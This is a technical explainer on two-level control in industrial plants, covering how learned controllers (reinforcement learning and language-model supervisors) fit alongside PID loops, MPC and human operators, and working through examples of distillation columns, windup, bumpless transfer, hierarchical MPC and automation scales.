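# Two-level control in industrial plants: how learned controllers, conventional controllers and human operators share the work

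## How a plant is controlled and where a learned controller can fit

A large industrial plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, runs under many automatic controllers. Each one reads a measurement, compares it with a target (the setpoint) and adjusts a valve, pump or heater to bring the measurement closer to the target. Operators supervise these controllers from a control room. They change setpoints, take over valves by hand and shut equipment down when they have to. This arrangement is about a century old. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, recounts that the first large continuous plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical.

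Companies have since added layers of slower controllers, which do more calculation, above the first ones. Learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in a simulator, are the newest type that could be added. A company that wants to use one has to decide which layer it will handle and what work the operators will still do.

### One column, layer by layer

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Feed enters near the middle. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a series of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid, the reflux, flows back down the column, and the rest leaves as the lighter product. The heavier product leaves at the bottom. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and valves control the flow of steam, cooling water, reflux and products.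 Product purity matters most and is the hardest to measure. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) notes that composition analysers are frequently out of service. The sensor and valve signals all pass through the distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers and screens that runs the controllers and that operators work from.

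The lowest automatic layer consists mostly of PID controllers, one for each loop of sensor and valve. If $e$ is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the controller's output is

$$u(t) = u_0 + K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + \tau_D\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Controllers in the 1920s had only the first term and settled slightly off target, so someone had to keep correcting $u_0$ by hand. The integral term made this correction automatic.

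One control loop can also adjust the setpoint of another, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. Castillo and Edgar (2009), in *Using a Distributed Control System (DCS) for Distillation Column Control*, describe a teaching column at the University of Texas at Austin that uses a cascade to hold the temperature at the condenser outlet. The temperature controller adjusts the setpoint of a flow controller, which moves the cooling-water valve. If a temperature controller moved a steam valve directly, every change in steam supply pressure would upset the temperature, but a flow loop in between corrects most of that disturbance first (*Don't Get Tangled By Control Loops*, Chemical Processing).

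Single loops still get in each other's way. Extra reflux purifies the top product but also changes the bottom one, and extra steam does the reverse. Engineers express this coupling as a relative gain, which equals 1 when two loops leave each other alone. On the simulated column in Rosenthal (2026), *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, it is about 36. Model predictive control (MPC) deals with the coupling by treating the variables together. Every few minutes it uses a model of the column to predict the measurements $y_k$ over the next $N$ steps, and it looks for the control moves $\Delta u_k$ that minimise

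$$\sum_{k=0}^{N}(y_k-y_s)^{T}Q\,(y_k-y_s)+\Delta u_k^{T}R\,\Delta u_k$$

while keeping within the limits that engineers have set. Here $y_s$ holds the setpoints, and the weights $Q$ and $R$ fix how much a deviation matters compared with a large move. MPC carries out the first move only, then measures and plans again. At the column's usual operating point, Rosenthal's MPC cut the accumulated composition error over five scenarios from 0.836 to 0.122 mole-fraction minutes, compared with well-tuned PID loops. No single choice of weights, however, did best both there and at other operating points. In industry MPC usually sits on top of the PID loops and hands them setpoints.

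Economic optimisation comes next, and it recalculates every few hours or days, according to Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*. It minimises the cost of feed and energy less the value of the products:

$$J = p_F F + p_Q Q_E - p_P P$$

where $F$, $Q_E$ and $P$ are the flows of feed, energy and product and each $p$ is a price. For the column, this settles how pure the product should be when steam is dear. Planners work above that level, over days and longer, and decide what the plant will make and how much of it.

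Few plants have every control layer. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reports that automatic optimisation is rare, MPC is less common than people expected around 1990, and manual control is "still common". Skogestad likewise finds that industry usually has no optimisation layer, so people optimise by hand or engineers build a rough version of the optimisation into the control layer. On many columns, the operator is therefore already the upper-level controller.

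Each layer, whether run by a person or a controller, has to respond more slowly than the layer below. Skogestad measures this separation as the ratio of the upper layer's response time to the lower layer's, $\tau_1/\tau_2$. The textbooks he cites recommend a ratio of at least 4 or 5. At about 3 or less, the layers begin to interfere with each other and the plant oscillates. A ratio of 10 leaves room for the plant to change, for example when a valve's effect weakens and the lower loop slows down. The drawback of this margin is that every added layer uses up some of the time available for control.

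Interlocks are outside this hierarchy. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, distinguishes trips from interlocks in *Control systems*. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and brings it back to a safe state. An interlock in the strict sense blocks an action by an operator or a controller that could start a hazard. Control papers often use "interlock" for both. For example, in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy*, interlock logic halts a simulated plant when the reactor passes 175 °C or a gauge pressure of 3,000 kPa. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of ordinary control that one fault does not disable both. On the column, a high-pressure trip would cut the steam regardless of commands from the layers above. That protects people and equipment from any bad controller, but it also stops production.

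### What the operator does

Every control loop has a mode, which determines who or what sets its setpoint and output. In manual mode, the operator sets the output, and the valve follows the operator instead of the algorithm (ABB manual on ManualsLib, *Single Loop Operation in Manual Mode*). In automatic mode, the operator can change the setpoint but not the output (same manual, *Single Loop Operation in Automatic Mode*). In cascade mode, the loop takes its setpoint from another controller, such as the primary loop in Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes*.

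Many systems also have a remote-output mode. A manual on ManualsOnline compares it to manual mode, except that an outside program supplies the output instead of the operator. The control-system maker Yokogawa says in its manual that this mode bypasses the loop's algorithm, which must initialise itself so that the valve does not jump on the return to automatic. These modes existed long before learned controllers, which can connect to the plant through them.

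In normal operation, most loops run in automatic or cascade. GlobalSpec's *Condensed Handbook of Measurement and Control* describes the operator as a supervisor who sets the controller's setpoint and leaves the controller to hold the process there. In practice, operators also attend to loops that control poorly. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy* reports that plants often leave their advanced loops in manual during routine operation, so operators do by hand the work those loops were meant to automate.

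According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, each alarm should point to a condition that needs timely action, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. The industry guideline EEMUA 191, summarised in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, allows an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Actual numbers can be far higher. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives an average of 1,500 alarms a day in petrochemicals, compared with the recommended 144, and peaks of 180 in ten minutes. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals, about a third of the consoles met the recommended average during normal operation.

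For planning purposes, HSE typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action at such a moment one time in ten. If a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, HSE accepts a lower failure rate, but no lower than one in a hundred. Any design that relies on an operator to catch a learned controller's mistakes should start from these rates.

Start-up is harder still. Before a wave of plant restarts, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2017) warned that staff must establish flows, levels, temperatures and pressures at roughly the same time, while running many automatic systems under manual control. A CSB safety digest repeats an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. That estimate comes from a 1992 survey of large property losses, so the exact multiple deserves little weight, but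 a 2010 study of refineries supports the general pattern, with half of the incidents occurring during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Staff may also have little experience of the steps because a continuous plant starts up so seldom, according to *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The records of such a plant will also contain few start-ups for a controller to learn from.

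### Reinforcement learning in the column's terms

Most of the learned controllers that engineers have tried on process plants are trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning (RL). The state is the information the controller receives, such as tray temperatures, pressure, levels and flows. It often includes the last few readings as well, because a column responds slowly. An action is a change the controller makes, for example to the steam valve or the reflux setpoint. After each step the controller receives a reward, a number that might fall with every unit of impurity and every kilogram of steam. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training adjusts the policy until the total reward is high.

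Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the same thing with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi_t(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action, $\phi_t$ the cost of a step and $\pi$ the policy. The formula uses an expectation because the same action can have different results. In the survey's toy example, a high coolant flow takes a process from medium to low temperature with probability 0.9 and leaves it at medium with probability 0.1. If the temperature stays at medium, a fixed list of actions would continue as if it had dropped, whereas a policy bases the next action on the actual state.

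MPC has a similar aim, but it solves an optimisation problem at every step, using a model that engineers can inspect. RL does the heavy computation beforehand, so the finished policy runs quickly, but the reasons for its actions are hard to read from its parameters. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard RL formulations do not themselves ensure that the loop is stable or that the measurement settles exactly on the setpoint. The integral term of a PID controller provides the second guarantee. The usual way of adding limits to RL keeps them only on average, so the pressure in a column could still exceed its limit at times and burst the column. The survey calls average limits typically insufficient for engineering systems.

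Nobody wants a controller to learn by trial and error on a working column. Himmel and colleagues explain that old plant records are a poor substitute, because equipment fouls and ages and engineers modify it, and that new experiments often mean stopping production. Developers therefore tend to train the controller in a simulator, but it may learn the simulator's errors.

Learned controllers can come from large language models as well as from RL. In 2026, both Rosenthal and *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy* put such models in the supervisor's role.

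### Above the loops or at the valve

This leaves two possible arrangements. In the first, the learned controller sits above the conventional ones and chooses their setpoints. In Rosenthal's column, for example, a language model proposes target compositions for the top and bottom products every five minutes, a limiter restricts how fast the targets may change, and only the conventional controllers move the valves. Bloor and colleagues describe an RL version in which the learned controller sets an economic schedule and MPC below it keeps the plant within its limits.

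In this arrangement, the learned controller routinely chooses the setpoints, and the operator keeps nearly everything else. The loops below look and behave as before. An operator who dislikes a setpoint can switch the loop from cascade to automatic and type in another, and if the learned controller fails, the loops can keep holding the last setpoints they received. Judging the setpoints is difficult because, as Rosenthal observes, a pair of targets can look reasonable and turn out to be unsafe a few cycles later, and by then the operator has probably turned to something else.

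In the other arrangement, the learned controller is at the bottom level and moves the valves itself, while a person or a higher-level coordinator sets its goal. An operator might ask for a level within a certain band and leave the valve positions to the learned controller. The loop is then in something like remote-output mode, with its PID algorithm bypassed. Operators can still choose the goal and switch the learned controller off, but there is no longer a working conventional loop between it and the plant. When they switch it off, a PID controller or an operator has to take over the valve at its last position, possibly in the middle of a disturbance. The fallback, meaning whatever takes over from the learned controller, therefore needs more careful design when the learned controller moves the valves than when it works above the conventional loops.

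Some designs fall between the two. Bloor and colleagues survey methods in which RL tunes a PID controller, or in which the PID structure forms part of the policy, so that engineers can still recognise the control law that moves the valve. In either position, the controller may only recommend actions or may take them without asking, and operators can choose how much freedom it has.

The rule about speed applies in both cases. If a learned controller steers the column over half an hour, the loops beneath it must respond within about three to six minutes. If it controls a valve, it must respond several times faster than whatever sets its targets. This is easy when a human changes a target twice a shift and harder when an MPC recalculates every few minutes.

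### Why plants want one

The simplest reason to add a learned controller is that operators still do some control work by hand. At an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan, operators were adjusting two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the staff had tried to automate the job with conventional methods and failed. Energy use also mattered, because the column could run on waste heat or bought steam, and people are likely to use more steam when they run such a column more cautiously.

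Manual work alone does not prove that a plant needs a learned controller. Yokogawa's *Advanced Process Control Application Achieves Major Process Improvements* describes tall columns in a methanol unit that even experienced operators struggled to keep stable by hand. The plant used advanced control software that runs on models identified from tests on the unit, without RL. Skogestad would try simpler combinations of PID loops, ratios and selectors before any large model. A fair test therefore compares a learned controller with the best conventional scheme the plant could realistically install and maintain, which is harder to beat than manual control.

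Managers often worry about losing expertise when staff retire, and there is some support for this worry, though more for engineers than for operators. Skogestad quotes the control engineer Myke King, who wrote in 2011 that in the oil and petrochemical industries the expertise to apply the older advanced control techniques was "even rarer" than an appreciation of their advantages. A controller that learns its own rules can appeal to a plant where nobody can design or retune a conventional scheme, but somebody still has to build the simulator, choose the reward and notice when the plant has changed so much that neither fits. The plant may therefore still lack expertise, but of a different kind.

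### What each kind of evidence can show

Engineers can use control theory to prove some properties of how two layers interact, such as how far apart their speeds must be to prevent oscillation. These proofs depend on assumptions that rarely account for an operator who is busy with another alarm.

Rosenthal ran PID, MPC and two versions of the language-model supervisor on one simulated column with the same disturbances and random seeds, so differences in the results come from the controllers. This comparison would not be possible on a working plant. But the study did not test a real column, its main results depend on one language model, and no operator took part.

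Researchers study operators by putting people in front of a simulated plant and timing how fast they notice a fault or take back control. These experiments can separate the effect of a display or an assistant from the effect of the operator's skill. But the sessions are usually short, and participants who know a fault is coming are more alert than operators on a quiet night shift.

Accident reports describe real operation, including the quiet shifts, and real consequences. They show how a failure can happen, but are a poor guide to how often. Of 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998, AIChE counted three that happened during the start-up of continuous equipment, and these killed 22 people. The figures show how severe a start-up accident can be, but they give no failure rate because nobody counted the start-ups that went well.

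A field trial exposes the controller to weather, worn valves and operators with a production target. It normally covers one site for weeks or months, and anyone comparing results before and after can easily credit the controller with the effects of a mild season or a change of feed. Years of routine use show whether the controller keeps working through maintenance shutdowns, staff changes and the ageing of the plant. Published accounts of routine use are a selective sample, though, because companies that switched a learned controller off have little reason to write about it. The accounts that do appear often come from interested parties. For example, Control Global produced its article on the ENEOS column with support from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller.

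## Control theory: what two levels of control must tell each other

An upper-level controller chooses a setpoint, a lower-level controller tries to reach it, and the upper level later receives a score for the result. Much of the theory of two-level control deals with what can go wrong between the choice and the score.

On the distillation column, let the upper level choose a steam-flow setpoint $r_k$ every $T$ minutes. The lower level moves the steam valve every second or so to bring the measured flow to $r_k$. If $c(t)$ is the combined cost per minute of impurity and steam, the score for that choice is

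$$R_k=-\int_{kT}^{(k+1)T}c(t)\,dt$$

and the upper level tries to make the total of these scores as high as possible. The score depends on the steam that the column actually received, which the upper level can influence only through the loop below it. Seen from above, the column and its flow controller form a single plant, and retuning the flow controller changes that plant. This is true whether the upper level is a person, an MPC or a learned controller.

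### How long to wait before judging a setpoint

Skogestad treats the lower loop as a first-order system. After a change of setpoint, the fraction of the gap that it has closed by time $t$ is

$$1-e^{-t/\tau_2}$$

where $\tau_2$ is the loop's time constant. With a time constant of 2 minutes, the loop has closed 63% of the gap after 2 minutes, 95% after 6, 98% after 8 and 99% after 10.

Suppose the upper level acts every 2 minutes and raises the setpoint from 5 to 6 tonnes per hour (t/h), but the flow has reached only 5.63 t/h by the next decision. A learner that evaluates the setpoint at that moment underestimates the effect of the increase and may raise the setpoint further. The remaining 0.37 t/h arrives during the next interval, and the learner attributes its effect to the next setpoint. The distortion is greater if the score covers the whole interval, as $R_k$ does, because the average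 increase in flow over the 2 minutes is only 37% of the step. With a 10-minute interval, the average is 80%.

The learner must wait longer to measure the effect of a change when measurements are delayed. If an analyser reports 3 minutes late, its reading shows none of the effect 2 minutes after the change and 97% of it after 10 minutes. Purity also responds more slowly than steam flow, so a suitable wait depends on the column as well as the valve.

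The minimum ratio of 4 between the response times of the two layers also follows from a short calculation. If both loops are first-order, the combined system's behaviour depends on the roots of

$$\tau_1\tau_2 s^2+\tau_1 s+1=0$$

where $\tau_1$ is the time constant of the upper loop. The roots are real, and the response free of oscillation, only if $\tau_1\ge 4\tau_2$. For the 2-minute steam loop, the upper loop needs a time constant of at least 8 minutes.

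The time constant $\tau_1$ can be long even when the interval $T$ is short, because a controller that acts every minute is still slow if it takes small steps. The danger of a short interval applies only to a learner that scores each choice at the end of that interval. Retraining can also use up the margin without any change to the plant, because a new policy that reacts more strongly makes $\tau_1$ smaller.

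A better model can reduce the need to wait. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) adds a term to the lower controller that responds to how fast the upper level is changing its demand. With this term, a cascade can remain stable even when both levels work at similar speeds. The paper's example also uses terms that cancel the plant's own dynamics, so engineers need a good model of the plant. This requirement is hard to meet on a column where they turned to learning because modelling was difficult.

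### What has to come back up

Suppose the upper level requests 10 t/h of steam, but supply pressure is low and the fully open valve can pass only 8. A learner that records only its own request will attribute the resulting purity and cost to 10 t/h. Requests for 8, 9 and 10 all produce the same result, so nothing in its data favours 8. When the supply pressure recovers, a request for 10 delivers 25% more steam than before, and the column may flood, with rising vapour holding the liquid up on the trays.

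To avoid this mistake, the upper level needs a separate signal that distinguishes a slow response from a valve at its limit. The achieved flow is not enough, because a healthy loop moving from 5 to 10 t/h also passes through 8 t/h after about 2 minutes.

| Signal from the lower level | In the steam example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved value | The flow is 8 t/h | The learner credits the effect of 8 t/h to 10 |
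| Saturation, with its direction | The valve cannot open further | The upper level keeps raising the setpoint to no effect |
| Mode | An operator has the loop in manual | The learner credits the operator's valve moves to its own setpoint |
| Feasible range | The loop can deliver 2 to 8 t/h | The upper level plans around steam that the plant cannot supply |

Conventional control systems already have ways to send most of this. Holobloc, a website that documents software blocks for industrial control, describes a standard connection between an upper and a lower block. The lower block sends a status of 0 if it is free to move, 1 if it has reached its high limit, 2 for its low limit and 3 for both. When the lower block is at one limit, an upper PID controller stops accumulating error in the blocked direction but can still move the other way. The lower block also sends its range, so the operator's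 screen can show how close a request is to the limit. If several controllers compete for one valve, each receives a signal showing whether the selector has chosen its output.

Some of these signals are available in the field devices. *How to Fully Benefit from Function Blocks of Foundation Fieldbus* demonstrates their use on a model plant in which a level controller sets the target of a flow controller. Engineers who connect a learned controller by having it write a number into the setpoint field leave these signals out, unless they also feed the return signals into its inputs and training data.

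### When control changes hands

When a valve reaches its limit before the flow reaches its setpoint, the integral term of a PID controller keeps growing, which engineers call integral windup. Take a flow controller with a gain of 5 percentage points of valve opening per t/h and an integral time of 5 minutes. It has just opened the valve fully, but the flow is still 2 t/h below the setpoint of 10 t/h. The integral grows by 2 points a minute, so half an hour later the calculated output is 160%. If the upper level now lowers the setpoint to 7 t/h, the proportional term falls by 15 points at once, but the integral falls by only 1 point a minute. The valve therefore stays fully open for another 45 minutes, and the column receives too much steam.

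The usual remedy, back-calculation, feeds the difference between the calculated output $v$ and the applied output $u$ back into the integral $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{K}{\tau_I}e+\frac{u-v}{T_t}$$

The tracking time $T_t$ determines how strongly the correction acts. If it is also 5 minutes, the calculated output in the example levels off at 110%. The same cut in setpoint brings it straight to 95%, and the valve starts to close immediately. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) compares restarts of a heating or cooling loop with and without back-calculation. Without it, the valve saturated after the restart and the loop overshot for a long time. With it, the recovery was well damped and almost the same as when the controller was disabled while the equipment was off. The review favors disabling the controller, which is simpler. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup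 Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) applies back-calculation to a cascade controller for an underwater vehicle.

In a cascade, windup can spread upwards. If the steam valve saturates, the flow loop misses its setpoint, and the temperature controller above it accumulates error as well. Skogestad's remedy is to compare the flow setpoint from the temperature controller with the measured flow only while the valve is saturated. At other times the flow normally lags behind its setpoint, and the upper controller should not treat that lag as a fault. A learned upper level needs the same protection if its inputs include accumulated error.

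A switch between controllers can also make the valve jump. If an operator has left the valve at 45% and the PID controller has meanwhile calculated 60%, the return to automatic moves the valve by 15 percentage points. One way to prevent this, and so make the transfer bumpless, is to set the controller's integral so that its first output is 45%. Another is for every controller to calculate changes in valve position and add them to one shared total. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) tested this second method by switching from manual to a proportional-integral controller, then to one that estimates and cancels disturbances, and back. The output stayed smooth whether the switch came during steady operation or during a transient.

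A learned controller at the valve could use the same shared total, so that its PID fallback would start from the last valve position. This removes the jump, but the fallback's next move may still be wrong. For example, if the learned controller was halfway through closing the valve because it predicted a pressure rise, the PID controller would start from the half-closed position without access to that prediction.

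The two levels need an agreed order of events for a transfer. In the connection that Holobloc describes, a lower loop outside cascade mode signals the upper block to suspend its calculation. When the operator returns the loop to cascade, the lower block sends up its current setpoint, say 6.5 t/h. The upper block copies this value into its own output and sends a confirmation, and the lower block accepts new setpoints only after receiving it. A PID controller can continue from 6.5 because its integral can absorb the difference. A learned policy that only maps the plant's state to a setpoint might output 9 immediately, so it needs a limiter like the one on Rosenthal's column.

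### A refrigerator coordinated by repeated predictions

Some designs send predictions as well as information about the present. In *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator*, Alamir, Bonnay and colleagues (2017) describe such a design for a research refrigerator in Grenoble that cools superconducting equipment with helium. They simulated two sections of the refrigerator, one containing a bath of liquid helium with a valve and a heater, and the other containing a turbine with an inlet valve. The controllers have to hold the bath level and two temperatures steady while experiments release unpredictable pulses of heat. If the gas leaving the turbine gets too cold, droplets form and can break the turbine.

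The sections disturb each other through pressures, temperatures and flows at a shared heat exchanger. When each section's MPC did not account for the other section, the simulated plant became unstable. Alamir and colleagues therefore added a coordinator that chooses three setpoints every 5 seconds.

1. The coordinator picks trial setpoints and guesses how the shared pressures, temperatures and flows will develop over the next 100 steps, about 8 minutes.
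2. Each local MPC plans its own moves, taking the trial setpoints and the guess as given.
3. Each sends back the effect its plan would have on the other section, together with its share of the plant-wide cost.
4. The coordinator mixes the old guess $v^{(i)}$ with the returned predictions $\hat v^{(i+1)}$ and repeats the exchange until the guess stops changing:

$$v^{(i+1)}=(1-\beta)\,v^{(i)}+\beta\,\hat v^{(i+1)}$$

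5. After doing this for a grid of trial setpoints, the coordinator fits a quadratic curve to the costs, $\hat J(r)=\tfrac12 r^TQr+f^Tr+c$, and calculates its minimum, $r=-Q^{-1}f$.
6. It sends these setpoints down as final. Each local MPC carries out its first move, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 works only if the corrections shrink. Let the matrix $M$ describe how a change in the guess changes the returned predictions. The exchange converges exactly when every eigenvalue of $(1-\beta)I+\beta M$ has a magnitude below 1. With a single shared signal and $M=-1.5$, accepting each new prediction in full ($\beta=1$) multiplies the error by $-1.5$ each round, so the error grows. Averaging the new prediction with the previous guess ($\beta=0.5$) multiplies the error by $-0.25$, so it shrinks. Alamir and colleagues also chose $\beta=0.5$. They tried 50 random starting guesses, and 400 rounds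 generally brought the change between rounds below $10^{-5}$. The coordinator never took more than 0.31 seconds to deliver its setpoints.

Both levels in this design act every 5 seconds, whereas the upper level usually acts more slowly than the lower one. The design relies on predictions instead of that difference in speed. The coordinator's objective function gives most weight to the end of the forecast, where a deviation counts about a million times as much as one halfway through. The coordinator therefore evaluates a setpoint mainly by where the plant is predicted to end up, before the plant gets there.

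The coordinator needs only the local controllers' costs, their predictions and the matrices that make up $M$, not their equations. Engineers could replace one local MPC with a PID controller and check convergence again. A neural network would be harder to include, because the proof assumes that local controllers respond linearly. The stability result also excludes constraints such as the limit on a real valve, which cannot open beyond 100%.

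### Two kinds of operator handover

Alamir and colleagues consider two ways for an operator to step in. In one, the operator fixes a setpoint that the coordinator would otherwise choose. The coordinator keeps the same cost curve and minimises it over the remaining setpoints:

$$r^{opt}=\arg\min_r \hat J(r)\quad\text{with } r_j=r_j^{operator}$$

When the operator fixes one setpoint, the coordinator may move the others, but nothing else changes. For example, a made-up cost of $r_1^2+r_1r_2+r_2^2$ is lowest when both setpoints are 0. If the operator fixes $r_1$ at 2, the coordinator moves $r_2$ to $-1$, which lowers the cost from 4 to 3. The operator's screen should show this move, since someone who changes one setpoint may not expect another to move.

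In the other kind of handover, the operator takes direct control of an actuator, such as the helium valve. The local MPC can no longer move that valve and must treat its position as an outside signal. In effect, the operator becomes a third section of the plant. This changes $M$, so the exchange may stop converging. Alamir and colleagues warn that some handovers may threaten stability or require retuning.

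Engineers could check these cases in advance. Three actuators give seven combinations that an operator might take over, which is manageable, but 20 give more than a million. The coordinator also needs a forecast of the operator's valve position for the next 8 minutes, and Alamir and colleagues do not say where it would come from. The simplest assumption is that the valve stays where the operator left it, but this is least likely to hold during an upset. They describe both handovers but did not simulate either one.

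### Five boilers and a demand they can meet

*A Hierarchical Architecture for the Coordination of an Ensemble of Steam Generators* (Spinelli, Longoni and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that relies much less on messages between levels. In the simulation, five boilers supply steam to a common load. Each boiler has conventional controllers that act every 10 seconds and settle in 120 seconds. Above them, a model predictive controller adjusts total steam production every 30 seconds, using one combined model that does not grow with the number of boilers. Every 150 seconds, or sooner if demand shifts, the top layer decides which boilers should run and what share of the steam each should supply.

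The top layer stores the limits of every boiler. If customers ask for more steam than the boilers can produce, it passes down the closest feasible value instead. It also restricts how fast production may change, so that the MPC never receives a target it cannot follow. In the earlier example, it would have set the target to 8 t/h in the first place. This works for limits that engineers have entered in advance, but if a valve sticks during operation, the lower layer still has to send that information up.

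The MPC acts well before the boilers have settled, which appears to break the rule about speed. It can do this because its model predicts the rest of their response. The top layer has no model of the boilers' dynamics, and its regular interval is longer than their settling time.

The top layer can also add and remove boilers during operation. As demand rose in the simulation, it started boiler 2 at 1,800 seconds and boiler 3 at 2,450, then dropped boiler 2 when demand fell. At each change the MPC rebuilt its combined model and adjusted its stored state and last output to match, which is a form of bumpless transfer. An operator could presumably take a boiler out of service the same way, by fixing its status to "off". That is easier than taking over a valve in the refrigerator, because the design already allows boilers to be added and removed.

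### Options: decisions that last

In reinforcement learning, a decision that takes time to carry out can be described as an option. An option has three parts: the states in which it may start, the policy it follows while it runs, and the condition that ends it. *Intelligent Process Supervision Using Renforcement Learning and Temporal Abstraction* (Martinez, 2002) gives the example of starting up a distillation column. An operator plans in steps such as "pressurize the column", each of which involves many valve movements.

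In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for RL, every action takes one time step. In a semi-Markov decision process, the time until the next decision can vary and may be random. If option $m$ starts in state $s$ and ends $k$ steps later in state $s'$, the learner updates its estimate of the option's value by

$$Q(s,m)\leftarrow Q(s,m)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma^{k}\max_{m'}Q(s',m')-Q(s,m)\right]$$

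Here $R$ is the reward collected while the option runs, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The exponent $k$ makes the discount depend on the option's length. With $\gamma=0.99$ per minute, whatever follows a 10-minute option counts for 90% of its value, and whatever follows a 30-minute option for 74%. Without the exponent, the learner would apply the same discount after both options.

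Martinez applied this to a simulated tank that smooths an irregular flow into a heater. The upper level chose among four behaviours: accumulate liquid, balance inflow and outflow, drain, or wait. Accumulation, for example, could start only when the tank was at most half full. A lower-level optimiser worked out the valve movements every 30 seconds. Training took about 5,000 episodes, each ending when the tank overflowed or emptied.

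Options suit setpoints well because an option can end when an event occurs, not only after a fixed time. A steam setpoint could end when the flow settles, a time limit passes, the valve saturates or an operator takes over. The learner would then no longer evaluate every choice after a fixed 2 minutes.

When an operator takes over, designers still have to decide how to score the learner for what happens next. If scoring stops at the takeover, the score leaves out the later effects of the trouble the learner handed over. If scoring continues, the learner gets credit for the operator's recovery. Designers could add a penalty for each takeover, but the learner might then avoid takeovers that the operator would have found useful. The mathematics of options works with any of these choices and does not help designers decide between them.

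### What the proof for two-level Q-learning assumes

Training both levels together is also difficult, because the upper level learns which goals work with a lower level that is still changing, while the lower level practises on goals that the upper level may soon stop setting. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) proves that both can still settle on optimal values. In its set-up, the upper level sets a goal every $T$ steps, and the lower level receives the plant's state, the goal and the number of steps since the goal last changed.

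Their proof again relies on separation of time scales, this time between the speeds at which the two levels learn. The upper level's learning steps must shrink toward zero relative to the lower level's, so that the lower level can adapt to each small change in the upper level's strategy. With the default settings in their tests, the upper level's steps start roughly 20 times smaller than the lower level's, and the ratio grows from there. In a plant, the lower level would need to both respond and learn faster than the upper level.

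The theorem has seven assumptions. Rewards must be bounded, and the sets of states, actions and goals must be finite. Both levels must learn from data that their current policies produce, and those policies must change smoothly with the estimated values. The learning steps must shrink at suitable rates. Both levels must try every action or goal in every state infinitely often, yet choose only the best ones in the long run. The last is a technical condition on how the policies behave when the estimated values become very large.

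Requiring finite sets is a serious restriction for a column, because ten temperatures, each rounded to 20 levels, already give about ten trillion states. Practical controllers use neural networks to generalise across these states, and the theorem does not cover neural networks. Requiring endless exploration is a worse problem, because the controller would have to try every dangerous goal in every dangerous state. It could do this in a simulator, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulator.

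Manenti and Iannelli tested the method on a small grid of rooms, where an agent had to reach a marked tile. The rewards converged, as the theorem predicts. Faster learning at the upper level made them converge sooner, but when it was too fast the agent could miss the best policy. The theorem covers only the limit of infinite training, so it does not show how good the controller is after a finite period, such as a month.

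### The operator in the equations

These proofs simplify the plant by assuming linear models, no constraints or a finite list of states, and they simplify the operator much more. Skogestad restricts his analysis to automatic decisions. Spinelli and colleagues reduce everything outside the boilers to a steam demand. Alamir and colleagues come closest to including an operator, whom they represent as a fixed setpoint or an extra signal.

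Manenti and Iannelli leave the operator out, which limits what their result can cover. In their equations, only the upper-level policy can change a goal, and the probability of a change before the end of an interval is zero. The model therefore rules out an operator typing in a new setpoint halfway through an interval. Engineers could extend the model to allow this, but they would have to specify how often operators intervene and in which states.

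A real operator also reacts to what the controllers do, forming another feedback loop around the plant. If operators kept making the ENEOS plant's 15-minute adjustments while a learned controller below them changed setpoints every 10 minutes, the two would work at nearly the same pace. Both might correct the same deviation, see that the combined correction was too large, and then both reverse. The condition $\tau_1\ge4\tau_2$ suggests that this is a risk, but nobody can estimate a person's time constant with much confidence. It may be minutes on a quiet shift and seconds during an alarm, and an operator attending to three other units may not respond at all.

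## How operators set which decisions may be automated

An operator and a learned controller are less likely to work against each other on the same valve if the operator decides beforehand which of them may move it and how far. Researchers have described such divisions of work since the 1970s, at first with scales that rank systems by how much the machine does.

### Scales of automation

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the wording that later became standard, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers the operator every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a set time.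 At levels 7 to 9 it acts without asking, and reports afterwards always at level 7, on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9, while at level 10 it ignores the operator.

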